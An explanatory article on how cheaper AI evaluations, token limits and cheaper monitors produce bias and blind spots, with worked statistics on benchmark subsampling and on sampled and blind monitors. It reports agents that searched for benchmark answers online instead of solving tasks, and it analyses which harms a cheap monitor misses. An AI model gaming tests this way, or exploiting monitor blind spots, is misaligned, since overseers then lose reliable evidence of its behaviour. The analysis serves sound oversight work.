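# How cutting the cost of AI evaluation and monitoring creates predictable blind spots

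## How does a cheaper check go wrong in a predictable way?

AI developers, and the institutes, academics and auditors who examine their systems from outside, have three main ways to find out what a system can do and how it behaves. An evaluation gives the system questions or tasks and scores the results; a standard set that many testers share is called a benchmark. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully so that the developer learns of weaknesses before an attacker does. A monitor, which can be a program, a second model or a person, reviews the inputs, outputs or internal states of a system in use for signs of harm. Each of these checks covers only some of the system's behaviour, and people use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

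Some ways of making a check cheaper make its results less precise, which more testing can fix. Others make the check miss the same kind of failure every time, and then more of the same testing only makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

### What the money goes on

Evaluation used to seem cheap compared with training, but it became more expensive when testers moved on to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One agent run can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. The cost depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.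 *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April article from the EvalEval Coalition, which collects evaluation results in a shared format, estimates that running the same programme eight times would cost about $320,000.

Grading can cost as much as the test. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch and split the work into 8,316 requirements, each graded pass or fail. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model for twelve hours cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead. Grading with o3-mini cost $66 per paper, and the EvalEval article puts the whole evaluation at about $9,500. Grading with o1 cost $830 per paper, about twice the cost of the agent's own work. The two graders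 agreed with human graders almost equally well on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed passes and false ones: o3-mini scored 0.83 and o1 scored 0.84. By these figures o3-mini is much better value, but the average would not show whether its extra errors all fell on one type of requirement.

Red-teaming has no fixed list of questions, so there is no natural point to stop spending on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about eighty years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Human experts and external testers also red-teamed the model, and OpenAI planned to continue the automated search after release.

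Monitoring takes more compute as a model is used more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a trained model). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, the company also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

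The usual ways to bring these bills down are:

- Fewer questions. Testers run a model on part of a benchmark and estimate the full score from that. The EvalEval article cites a cut from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks it reports reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times.
- Lower limits on the time a model gets, the amount of text it may read and write, or the number of tries. Starace and colleagues stopped their agents after 12 hours "for practical reasons".
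- Fewer attack attempts in red-teaming.
- A cheaper monitor or grader, such as a small model in place of a large one.
- Review of flagged cases only. In PaperBench, a program searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, such as those of the original authors' code, and people then reviewed the matches. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

### Noise and bias

Suppose a check yields an estimate of some true quantity, such as the share of tasks that a model can do. Noise is the part of the error that varies at random from one repetition to the next, and it shrinks as testers average more repetitions. Bias is the part that keeps its direction and size however often they repeat the same check. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

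mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and the bias is the distance from that average to the truth. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, because each estimate's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimates' distances above and below their own average cancel. If testers average n independent repetitions, they divide the variance by n but don't change the bias.

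If a check reads 5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 11.2 points. Averaging four runs reduces the error to 7.1 points and averaging a hundred reduces it to 5.1, but averaging a million still leaves the 5-point bias.

A biased check can still be the better choice when money is short. If this one costs a tenth as much as an unbiased check with the same scatter, a budget for three unbiased runs pays for thirty biased ones, which give a lower mean squared error (28 against 33). With a budget for four unbiased runs, the unbiased check has the lower error (25 against 27.5), and its advantage grows as the budget increases.

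Averaging only works on whatever the repetition draws afresh, and a rerun of the same questions does not draw new questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, under two different prompts. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a model's score is

(σ² + μ/R) / N

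where σ² measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems and μ how much its result on one problem varies between runs. More runs shrink only the μ term. That term was small to begin with, since about 80% of problems came out the same way on all five runs. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that gained most.

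Agents probably vary more between runs than that. The EvalEval article cites a case from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which success falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counts only if all eight runs succeed. Reruns also help more when a tester is comparing two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources of noise across a very large number of model pairs. When both models answer the same questions, much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. Averaging reruns reduces only that variation. An unlucky draw of questions also adds noise, which only new questions can reduce.

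Repeating a test or adding similar tasks does not remove bias. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, and it would still score about 38% if a tester ran it eight times or wrote a thousand more tasks on the same pattern.

PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that saves money by grading the agent's code without running it, and this directly biases the score. Starace and colleagues estimate that Code-Dev halves the running cost to about $4,000 and cuts grading to $10 per paper. The same o1 agent scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test, with a standard error below one point on each. Someone who mistook the Code-Dev score for the full score would be 19 points too high, and the small standard error would not reveal the mistake.

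Starace and colleagues offer Code-Dev only as a rough preliminary indication, and they fitted a line that converts a Code-Dev score into a full-test score by multiplying it by 0.45 and adding 5 points. This turns o1's 43.4% into 24.5%, almost exactly its score on the full test. Testers can therefore correct for a bias once they have measured it, but measuring it takes at least some runs of the full test. The correction works for the average but much less well for single results. The correlation between o1's results on the two versions was 0.48, so the Code-Dev results account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full ones. A line fitted to o1 also may not suit the next model.

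It is easiest to see how far a large sample can mislead when the true answer is known. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared surveys with the official count of first Covid-19 vaccinations among American adults. A survey that recruited respondents through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel that recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was 4.2 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

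Part of the reason is that the Facebook sample contained too many people with college degrees, who were more often vaccinated, and its weighting did not adjust for education. Adding more respondents of the same kind would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the survey's April results were about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A monitor that reads every message a company's model produces has the same problem if it detects some kinds of harm much better than others, and the company seldom has an official count to check it against.

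### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of failure that a check has little or no chance of detecting, however often it occurs. A check can miss every failure of one kind and still have only a tiny bias in its overall count. If one kind of incident makes up 2% of all incidents, a monitor that misses only those undercounts the total by 2%. Nobody would notice that in the total, even if those incidents were the worst ones.

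Kapoor and colleagues found an example when they used a language model to help them read the agents' logs on four benchmarks. Instead of solving the task, some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In flight-booking tasks, some had used the wrong credit card. A scoring program that only compares final answers with the answer key gives full marks for a looked-up answer every time. Reading logs costs more than comparing answers, and a tester can skip it without changing the score. PaperBench's search for forbidden addresses has a similar gap. A copy of the original code at an address missing from the list produces no match, so the human reviewers get nothing to check.

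### A sampled monitor and a blind one

A company might have the budget for one of two monitors. The expensive one has a recall of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the harmful cases it reads, but the budget covers only a random 10% of traffic. The cheap one costs a tenth as much per item, so the same budget covers all traffic. It catches 60% of harmful cases overall, but it never catches one kind, which it cannot recognise.

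The expensive monitor has a 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 chance of catching any single incident. Out of 1,000 incidents of all kinds, it would catch about 95, and the cheap monitor would catch about 600. A company that compared the two designs on this figure alone would pick the cheap one.

The comparison changes for the kind of incident that the cheap monitor cannot recognise. The expensive monitor misses one such incident with probability 0.905, and it misses n of them in a row with probability 0.905ⁿ. The chance that it has caught at least one is 1 − 0.905ⁿ, which rises quickly:

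| Incidents of this kind so far | Sampled expensive monitor has caught at least one | Cheap monitor has caught at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 0% |
| 30 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0% |

The cheap monitor is better than the sampled one at stopping harm as it happens, provided it recognises that kind of harm. It reads every item, so the company can block an incident on the spot, even one that will only happen once. The sampled monitor lets through about 27 of the first 30 incidents of the unrecognised kind, and if any of them is a disaster, the company may well discover the problem too late.

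The sampled monitor is better at revealing that a kind of failure exists. Dividing the number of catches by 0.095 also gives the company a fair estimate of how common the failure is. One catch may be enough for engineers to look for similar cases and adjust the cheap monitor, which on its own gives them no reason to look.

The 95% chance of discovery in the table depends on three assumptions. First, the expensive monitor must have 95% recall for this particular kind of incident, not just on average. If it has the same blind spot as the cheap monitor, it will catch nothing either. Second, the incidents must enter the sample independently. If all 30 occur in one long session and the company samples whole sessions, it has a one in ten chance of reading any of them. Third, the sample must come from all traffic. If the company saves money by passing the expensive monitor only what the cheap one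 has flagged, this kind of incident never reaches the expensive monitor, and the chance of discovery is zero however many incidents occur.

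## When does testing on fewer questions mislead?

Subsampling estimates a full benchmark score from some of the questions. If testers pick the questions at random, the estimate is noisy, but asking more questions reduces the noise. Many newer methods also draw on source models, which are earlier models that have already answered the whole benchmark. These methods are usually more accurate than a random sample when the new model resembles the source models, but when it is much stronger, most of them are less accurate, often far less, and asking more questions hardly helps.

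### From a few answers to a full score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a tester can afford to ask a new model 50 of them. The simplest way is to draw the 50 at random and take the share of right answers as the estimate. Its standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's true score and n the number of questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, this comes to 7 points with 50 questions and 3.5 points with 200. The tester needs no source models, and the estimate is right on average for weak and strong models alike.

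Other methods start from a table with a row for each source model and a column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it answered incorrectly.

With Anchor Points, the tester looks for questions that can stand in for others. A clustering program groups questions that the same source models got right. The tester asks the new model only the most central question in each group and weights each answer by the size of its group. If one question stands for 40 of the 1,000, a right answer to it adds 4 percentage points to the estimate.

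tinyBenchmarks relies on item response theory, a statistical model that exam designers use. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

where θ is the model's ability, β is how hard the question is, and α is how sharply success rises with ability. With α = 1 and β = 2, a model of ability 2 has an even chance and a model of ability 4 has an 88% chance. The tester fits α and β for every question to the source models' results, clusters the questions on those numbers, and asks the new model one question from each cluster. The answers give the most likely θ. The tester then uses the formula to fill in the questions that the model never saw, and averages the real and predicted results. A common version mixes this figure with a weighted average like the one in Anchor Points.

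Regression is more direct. The tester knows each source model's answers to the 50 questions and its full score. The tester chooses a weight for each question to bring the weighted answers as close as possible to the full scores, then applies the same weights to the new model's answers. There are often fewer source models than questions, so testers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, refine both the choice of questions and the regression. They add questions one at a time, favouring those whose results reveal most about a source model's full score and overlap least with the questions already chosen. They also let the regression use pairs of questions, not just single ones.

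### Why a few questions are often enough

Benchmark questions overlap. A model that solves one algebra problem will probably solve a similar one, so the second answer adds little information. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues survey 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and give this overlap as the main reason shrinking works. They cite evidence that fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those from the full set on three widely used tests: LongBench (long documents), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

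*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. The researchers had full results for more than 80 models on each benchmark. They randomly chose three quarters of these as source models, whose full results the methods could use, and tested each remaining model on 50 questions. They repeated this 100 times with new random splits. The score on a random sample of questions differed from the full score by 4.8 points on average. Fitting a regression to the same kind of random sample reduced the average error to 2.9 points, and the percentage reduction, averaged across benchmarks, was 37%.

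Choosing the questions carefully reduced the error only slightly more. When Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of questions and kept the one that predicted best, the error fell to 2.7 points. On average, 100 random questions left an error of 3.3 points, more than 50 questions with a regression. This does not support their claim that a random sample of twice the size beats every method even on familiar models.

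Bowyer and colleagues got a larger gain with their selected questions. They used 30 source models and 10% of the questions on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models. The root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than a plain average, was 1.93 points for their method and 3.54 for a random sample. To test the method on an unfamiliar model family, they removed one developer's family from the source models and predicted the scores of the removed models. The error hardly changed (1.92 points, against 1.90 on the same six benchmarks with no family removed). The remaining source models still covered the whole range of scores, so the test did not show how well the method predicts models stronger or weaker than its source models.

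### Models stronger than any source model

A new flagship model may well be better than every model that already has full results. Zhang and colleagues imitated this situation by ranking the models on each benchmark, using the weaker half as source models and predicting the scores of the top 30%. The random sample had an error of 4.6 points, about the same as before. Regression on a random sample, which had been very accurate on familiar models, had an error of 13.6 points.

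With 200 questions instead of 50, the random sample's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, about the halving that the square-root formula predicts. The regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Noise would have shrunk much more, so most of the regression's error must be bias.

The tests by Bowyer and colleagues agree. Their root-mean-square errors, in points, were:

| Method | Source models from the whole range | Source models from the weaker 70% | Source models from the weaker half |
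|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 |
| Item response theory (mixed version) | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Random sample | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |

In both right-hand columns, the new models are the top 30% on each benchmark. When the source models come from the weaker 70%, the strongest models available as sources rank just below the weakest new models. Even then, the method that works best on familiar models is more than twice as far off as a random sample. It also puts 21% of pairs of the stronger models in the wrong order, compared with 8% for familiar models, while a random sample gets about 12% wrong in both cases.

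Some methods failed worse than others. Item response theory came close to the random sample in both studies. Anchor Points did much better for Zhang and colleagues, at 5.6 points against 4.6 for the random sample, than it did for Bowyer and colleagues. This may be because Zhang and colleagues usually had more source models, but neither paper establishes this. One method that uses source models beat the random sample slightly in both studies, because it corrects its predictions with the new model's answers to randomly drawn questions.

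### Does the predictor score strong models too low?

If every source model got a question wrong, its column in the table is all zeros and cannot distinguish better source models from worse ones. Including it therefore has no benefit in the selection step of Bowyer and colleagues. If it is selected anyway, ridge regression gives it a weight of exactly zero, because any other weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Either way, answering it correctly does not raise a new model's estimated score.

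Suppose every source model failed the same 300 of the 1,000 questions. A new model solves 200 of those 300 and 600 of the other 700, so its true score is 80%. A predictor that perfectly estimates the new model's score on the 700 will still report 60% overall, because every source model scored zero on the 300. Testing the new model on two or four times as many questions could still give 60%. Few real benchmarks divide this cleanly, but questions that only one or two source models solved cause a weaker form of the same problem.

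A regression also pulls its predictions towards the average source model. Suppose the source models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions adds noise of about 7 points. The best straight line for predicting the full score from the sample score then has a slope of 10²/(10² + 7²), or 0.67. This is sensible for models from the same group, since a sample score of 80% would be partly luck for one of them. But a new model whose true score is 80% will get an average prediction of 40 + 0.67 × 40, or about 67%. This part of the error does shrink with more questions. At 200 questions, the slope is 0.89 and the average prediction is about 76%.

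Clustering produces less regular errors. The 300 questions that no source model solved have identical results, so they form one group, and the tester asks only one of them. The new model deserves 20 points for the group, but it receives 30 if it answers that question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Item response theory is probably more accurate here because its predicted scores on the hard questions keep rising for models stronger than all the source models.

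All of this suggests that a regression scores strong models too low, but neither paper reports whether its estimates for stronger models were too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues average the absolute gap between the estimate and the true score, and Bowyer and colleagues give absolute and squared errors, all of which drop the sign. The only evidence on direction comes from Bowyer and colleagues' plots for ordinary source and test models, where the predictor scored the weakest models too high and the strongest too low. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the selected questions on models much better or worse than the source models.

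When errors scatter around zero in a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 80% of the root-mean-square error. Their best method had exactly that ratio on familiar models. On the stronger models the ratio was 93% (10.54 points against 11.36), so the misses must have been fairly uniform in size. A shift of about 10 points in one direction, with a scatter of about 4 points around it, would produce those figures. For Anchor Points the ratio stayed at 77%, as expected if its errors went both ways. Together with the reasoning about zero weights, this makes an underestimate the most likely explanation. The published tables cannot prove it, but someone with the raw predictions could check it in minutes.

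The direction of the error matters a great deal for safety tests. A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skills. A model with a true score of 68% would then be released without them if its estimated score were 10 points too low. A random sample of 50 questions might also give an estimate that low, but a second random sample probably would not.

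### How small a difference can a subset detect?

Subsets also mislead through noise alone. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) asked how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three harder benchmarks, and split the models randomly into source models and new ones, so the new models were no stronger overall.

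With 10 questions, no method could reliably rank two models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points, and a random sample needed 20. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no set of 10 questions identified the better one more than 65% of the time.

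Testing on more questions fixed most of this. On BIG-bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the smallest gap between models that tinyBenchmarks could detect fell from 16 points with 10 questions to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. At about 250 questions, random sampling did as well as the more sophisticated methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all of them could detect gaps of 2 points. With 500 questions on MMLU-Pro, many methods, including random sampling, correctly ranked models 2 points apart more than 90% of the time.

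Anchor Points was an exception. It was the best method with 10 questions and the worst with 1,000. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its clusters vary so much in size. With 1,000 clusters on MMLU-Pro, 47% contained a single question, while the largest 10% contained half of the benchmark. Many of the tested questions therefore hardly affected the score, and in the large clusters one answer still represented many questions.

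This noise matters more when the models being compared have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each and found that 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No method could rank such pairs reliably with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs undecided. Someone who knows this can report a tie or test on more questions. In their survey, Ling and colleagues also recommend leaving the comparison open when a subset cannot separate two models.

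### The case for random subsets

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for small benchmarks, and it supports choosing their questions almost at random. The study tested random subsets of 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a random 20% of the questions gave scores within 2.1 points of the full scores on average. Random subsets were less accurate on the ten agent benchmarks, where the average error was 3.7 points with 20% of the tasks and 13.3 points with 2%.

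They also show why an unlucky draw is worse than it looks. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises nearly every model's score at once. If the models' results on individual questions have a standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ, the standard deviation of this common shift is

c · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where M is the number of models and c depends only on how many questions the tester keeps. Testing more models shrinks the second term under the root and leaves the first one alone. With 50 of 1,000 questions, σ = 0.5 and, as an example, ρ = 0.3, the common shift has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points however many models the tester runs.

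A subset of questions can be easier or harder than the full test by chance, which shifts scores. The shift is random noise if testers draw new questions each time, but many draw a subset once and reuse it for every later model, which makes the shift a bias. If that subset is 4 points too easy, every model scores about 4 points too high. The bias mostly cancels when testers compare two models on the same subset, but it matters when they compare a score with a fixed safety limit.

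A fixed subset can also miss a kind of failure by chance. If 1% of a large benchmark's questions deal with that failure, a random 50 will include none of them about 61% of the time. A tester who draws new questions for each model will soon include some, but one who reuses the same 50 may never discover the gap.

BestRand, proposed by Ling, Zhong and colleagues, reduces the risk of drawing an unrepresentative subset. The tester draws a random pool four times as large as the subset and runs five earlier models on it. A program then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which those five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. The new model's estimated score is its average on that subset, with no learned prediction. On the text benchmarks at 20%, BestRand lowered the average error from 2.1 to 1.7 points and halved the risk of a large error compared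 with three strong alternatives.

BestRand also stayed accurate on stronger models. When the five earlier models came from the low scorers and the new models from the high scorers, its average error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a random sample and about 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks. This is much milder than the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found, probably because BestRand uses earlier models only to choose between random draws, so their limits have very little effect on the result. SparseEval, a learned predictor in the same comparison, missed by 16 points or more on the stronger models, but it was already more than 11 points off on ordinary ones, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of model strength.

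The weakness of the learned methods may not matter much during training, when developers test dozens of slightly different versions of one model. These versions may well fall within the range of earlier ones that have full results. Bowyer and colleagues have this use of compression in mind. The survey recommends compression for such repeated internal tests but accepts that formal reports often still need the full benchmark. It found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, and it calls for new tests of each subset as stronger models appear.

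### Skipping whole benchmarks

Developers can save more by leaving out entire benchmarks and predicting the missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Where the records were complete, two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the differences between models. The first tracks general ability, and the second separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at web research and competition mathematics.

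Zeng and Papailiopoulos's program, BenchPress, estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. With five well-chosen benchmarks, half of the predictions were within 3.93 points of the published score. They also tested it on 27 newly released models, using five known scores per model and otherwise only records from before each release. The median error was 4.83 points, so the method worked fairly well on newer models, at least in the typical case.

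Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large misses would dominate an average, but a safety tester would most want to know about those misses. BenchPress describes each model with two numbers, which cannot capture a model that is ordinary at everything except, say, designing cyberattacks. It would predict roughly the score that similar models got, and the tester would have skipped the one benchmark that could show otherwise. This is an inference from how the method works, since the headline errors do not single out such models. It has some support, because a benchmark listed simply as "Safety" is among the five that follow the general-ability number least closely.

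Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark with predictable scores can still show where a model fails, how it handles new kinds of data and whether it has seen the test questions before. BenchPress gives a 90% interval for each prediction, which can help a tester decide what to run. But the interval is based on how well past scores fitted the pattern, so a model that breaks the pattern in a new way could score well outside the interval.

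### Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty

Agent tasks are expensive, so testers may want to keep only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This makes good statistical sense because a task separates agents in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that passed it. That value is 0.25 when 50% pass and less than 0.05 when 5% pass. If nearly every agent passes a task, or nearly every agent fails it, the tester learns almost nothing from running it again about which of those agents is better. Bowyer and colleagues' method of selecting questions also ended up favouring medium difficulty, although it has no such rule built in.

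The survey treats filtering questions by past results as a borderline kind of compression, because testers score the filtered set directly and do not try to estimate the score on the full set. The filtered set is in effect a new benchmark, and the survey says benchmarks cleaned up in this way need to be validated again.

No experiment in these papers measures what a 30 to 70% filter hides, but the rule itself implies at least two blind spots. It removes every task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents passed, and a new ability would show up first on those tasks. It also removes the tasks that more than 70% passed, so a new agent that has started to fail at something easy will look as reliable as before.

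Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and by this rule 30 are easy, 40 middling and 30 hard. An older agent passes 29 of the easy tasks, 34 of the middling ones and 3 of the hard ones, for a full score of 66%. A newer agent passes the same tasks plus 15 more hard ones, and scores 81%. On the filtered set, which contains only the middling tasks, both agents score 34 out of 40, or 85%. The filtered set hides the entire improvement, however often the tester repeats the runs. This is true even if the improvement appears only when the agent has a large token budget.

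A random sample of 40 of the same 100 tasks would cost about as much to run. It would contain about 12 of the hard tasks and, on average, show the newer agent 15 points ahead, give or take 4 or 5 points.

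## What do limits on tokens, time and attempts hide about a model's abilities?

Testers can also save money by keeping every question but stopping each run sooner. They limit the time, steps, dollars or tokens (units of text the agent reads and writes) allowed for each task, and mark the task as failed if the agent hasn't solved it by then. Some of those runs would have succeeded with a higher limit, so scores from short runs tend to be too low, and repeating the short runs doesn't raise them.

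### Unfinished runs count as failures

Suppose an agent can solve four of five tasks, and needs 200,000 tokens for the first, 800,000 for the second, 3 million for the third and 20 million for the fourth. It scores 40% with a limit of 1 million tokens and 80% with a limit of 50 million. Repeating the test with the lower limit gives 40% again. A real agent's token use varies between runs, so it may occasionally solve the third task within 1 million tokens, but its average score will still be too low to reflect what it can do.

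Statisticians call this kind of missing information censoring. When a medical trial ends after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived at least that long, and they don't record them as immortal. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. If T is the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task and C is the number at which the tester stops it, the tester observes only

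min(T, C)

When a run is stopped at its limit, the tester knows that the agent needed more than the limit allowed, but not whether it would have finished one step later or never. A tester who marks the run as a failure assumes that the agent would never have finished.

Testers can avoid that assumption by plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, defined such a curve for a large study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For N runs, the height of the curve at t tokens is

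S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where sᵢ is 1 if run i ever produced a correct answer and 0 if it didn't, κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when that answer first appeared, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if that happened within t tokens and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the curve rises to 20% at 200,000 tokens, 40% at 800,000, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 20 million.

Testers can use one set of long runs to plot a model's score at every lower limit. Short runs don't show how the model would score with a higher limit. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains.

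The curve never falls because it counts a task as solved from the first correct answer, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This scoring favors the agent when nobody tells it which answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in such runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

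### What larger token budgets revealed

The study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every test. Six of them, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model ran every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. McFadyen and colleagues put the budgets at ten to a thousand times the usual benchmark defaults. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ended the run if the first kept repeating the same answer.

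| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
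| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have spreads almost as large as the gains, so some models probably gained very little and others 20 points or more. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks. Those tasks are public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit covers only the text a model writes, while the study's budgets also count what it reads, so the starting point is a little too strict and probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. The results are good evidence that the usual limits hide some ability on these two benchmarks, but they don't show precisely how much.

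McFadyen and colleagues measured the 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro from the highest published limit, which allows an agent 250 turns, or about 16 million tokens by their estimate. Other testers allow only 50 turns, or about half a million tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The small gain therefore means that 16 million tokens are enough for these models under this set-up, but it doesn't show that a tester can safely cut the budget to 1 million.

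All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools in that test, and AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

Hacking tasks allow that kind of checking, and the study reused AISI's earlier results on two sets of them. In the first, ten models attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models' scores were still rising at the limit. The study counts a score as rising if it gains at least 1 point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of the budget needs to add only 0.3 points. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were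 still improving at the limit. The oldest model appeared to be stuck at a low level, and the newest was already completing most of the steps.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Where that pattern holds, cutting a limit from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens lowers the success rate by more than four times the gain from one doubling. AISI warns that the samples were too small for precise success rates and that results may differ in other subjects.

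Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score belongs. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards, that report results on the study's five main benchmarks. Of these, 69% didn't report a token limit and 56% didn't say how many times the model attempted each task.

### A fixed limit hides more of newer models

A limit on tokens, time or attempts distorts measured progress when it lowers some models' scores by more than others'. Suppose an older model scores 30% with a small budget and 35% with a large one, while its successor scores 40% and 60%. The improvement is 10 points with the small budget and 25 with the large one.

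McFadyen and colleagues looked for this pattern task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. On all six remaining benchmarks, newer models had more tasks within reach. The gains were significantly larger on harder tasks for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, but Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench showed no such tendency. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, except on HealthBench.

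On four of the six benchmarks, however, newer models needed fewer tokens to solve a task within their reach, so a fixed limit is less of an obstacle on those tasks. The overall effect depends on whether this saving outweighs the larger token budgets that newly reachable tasks require.

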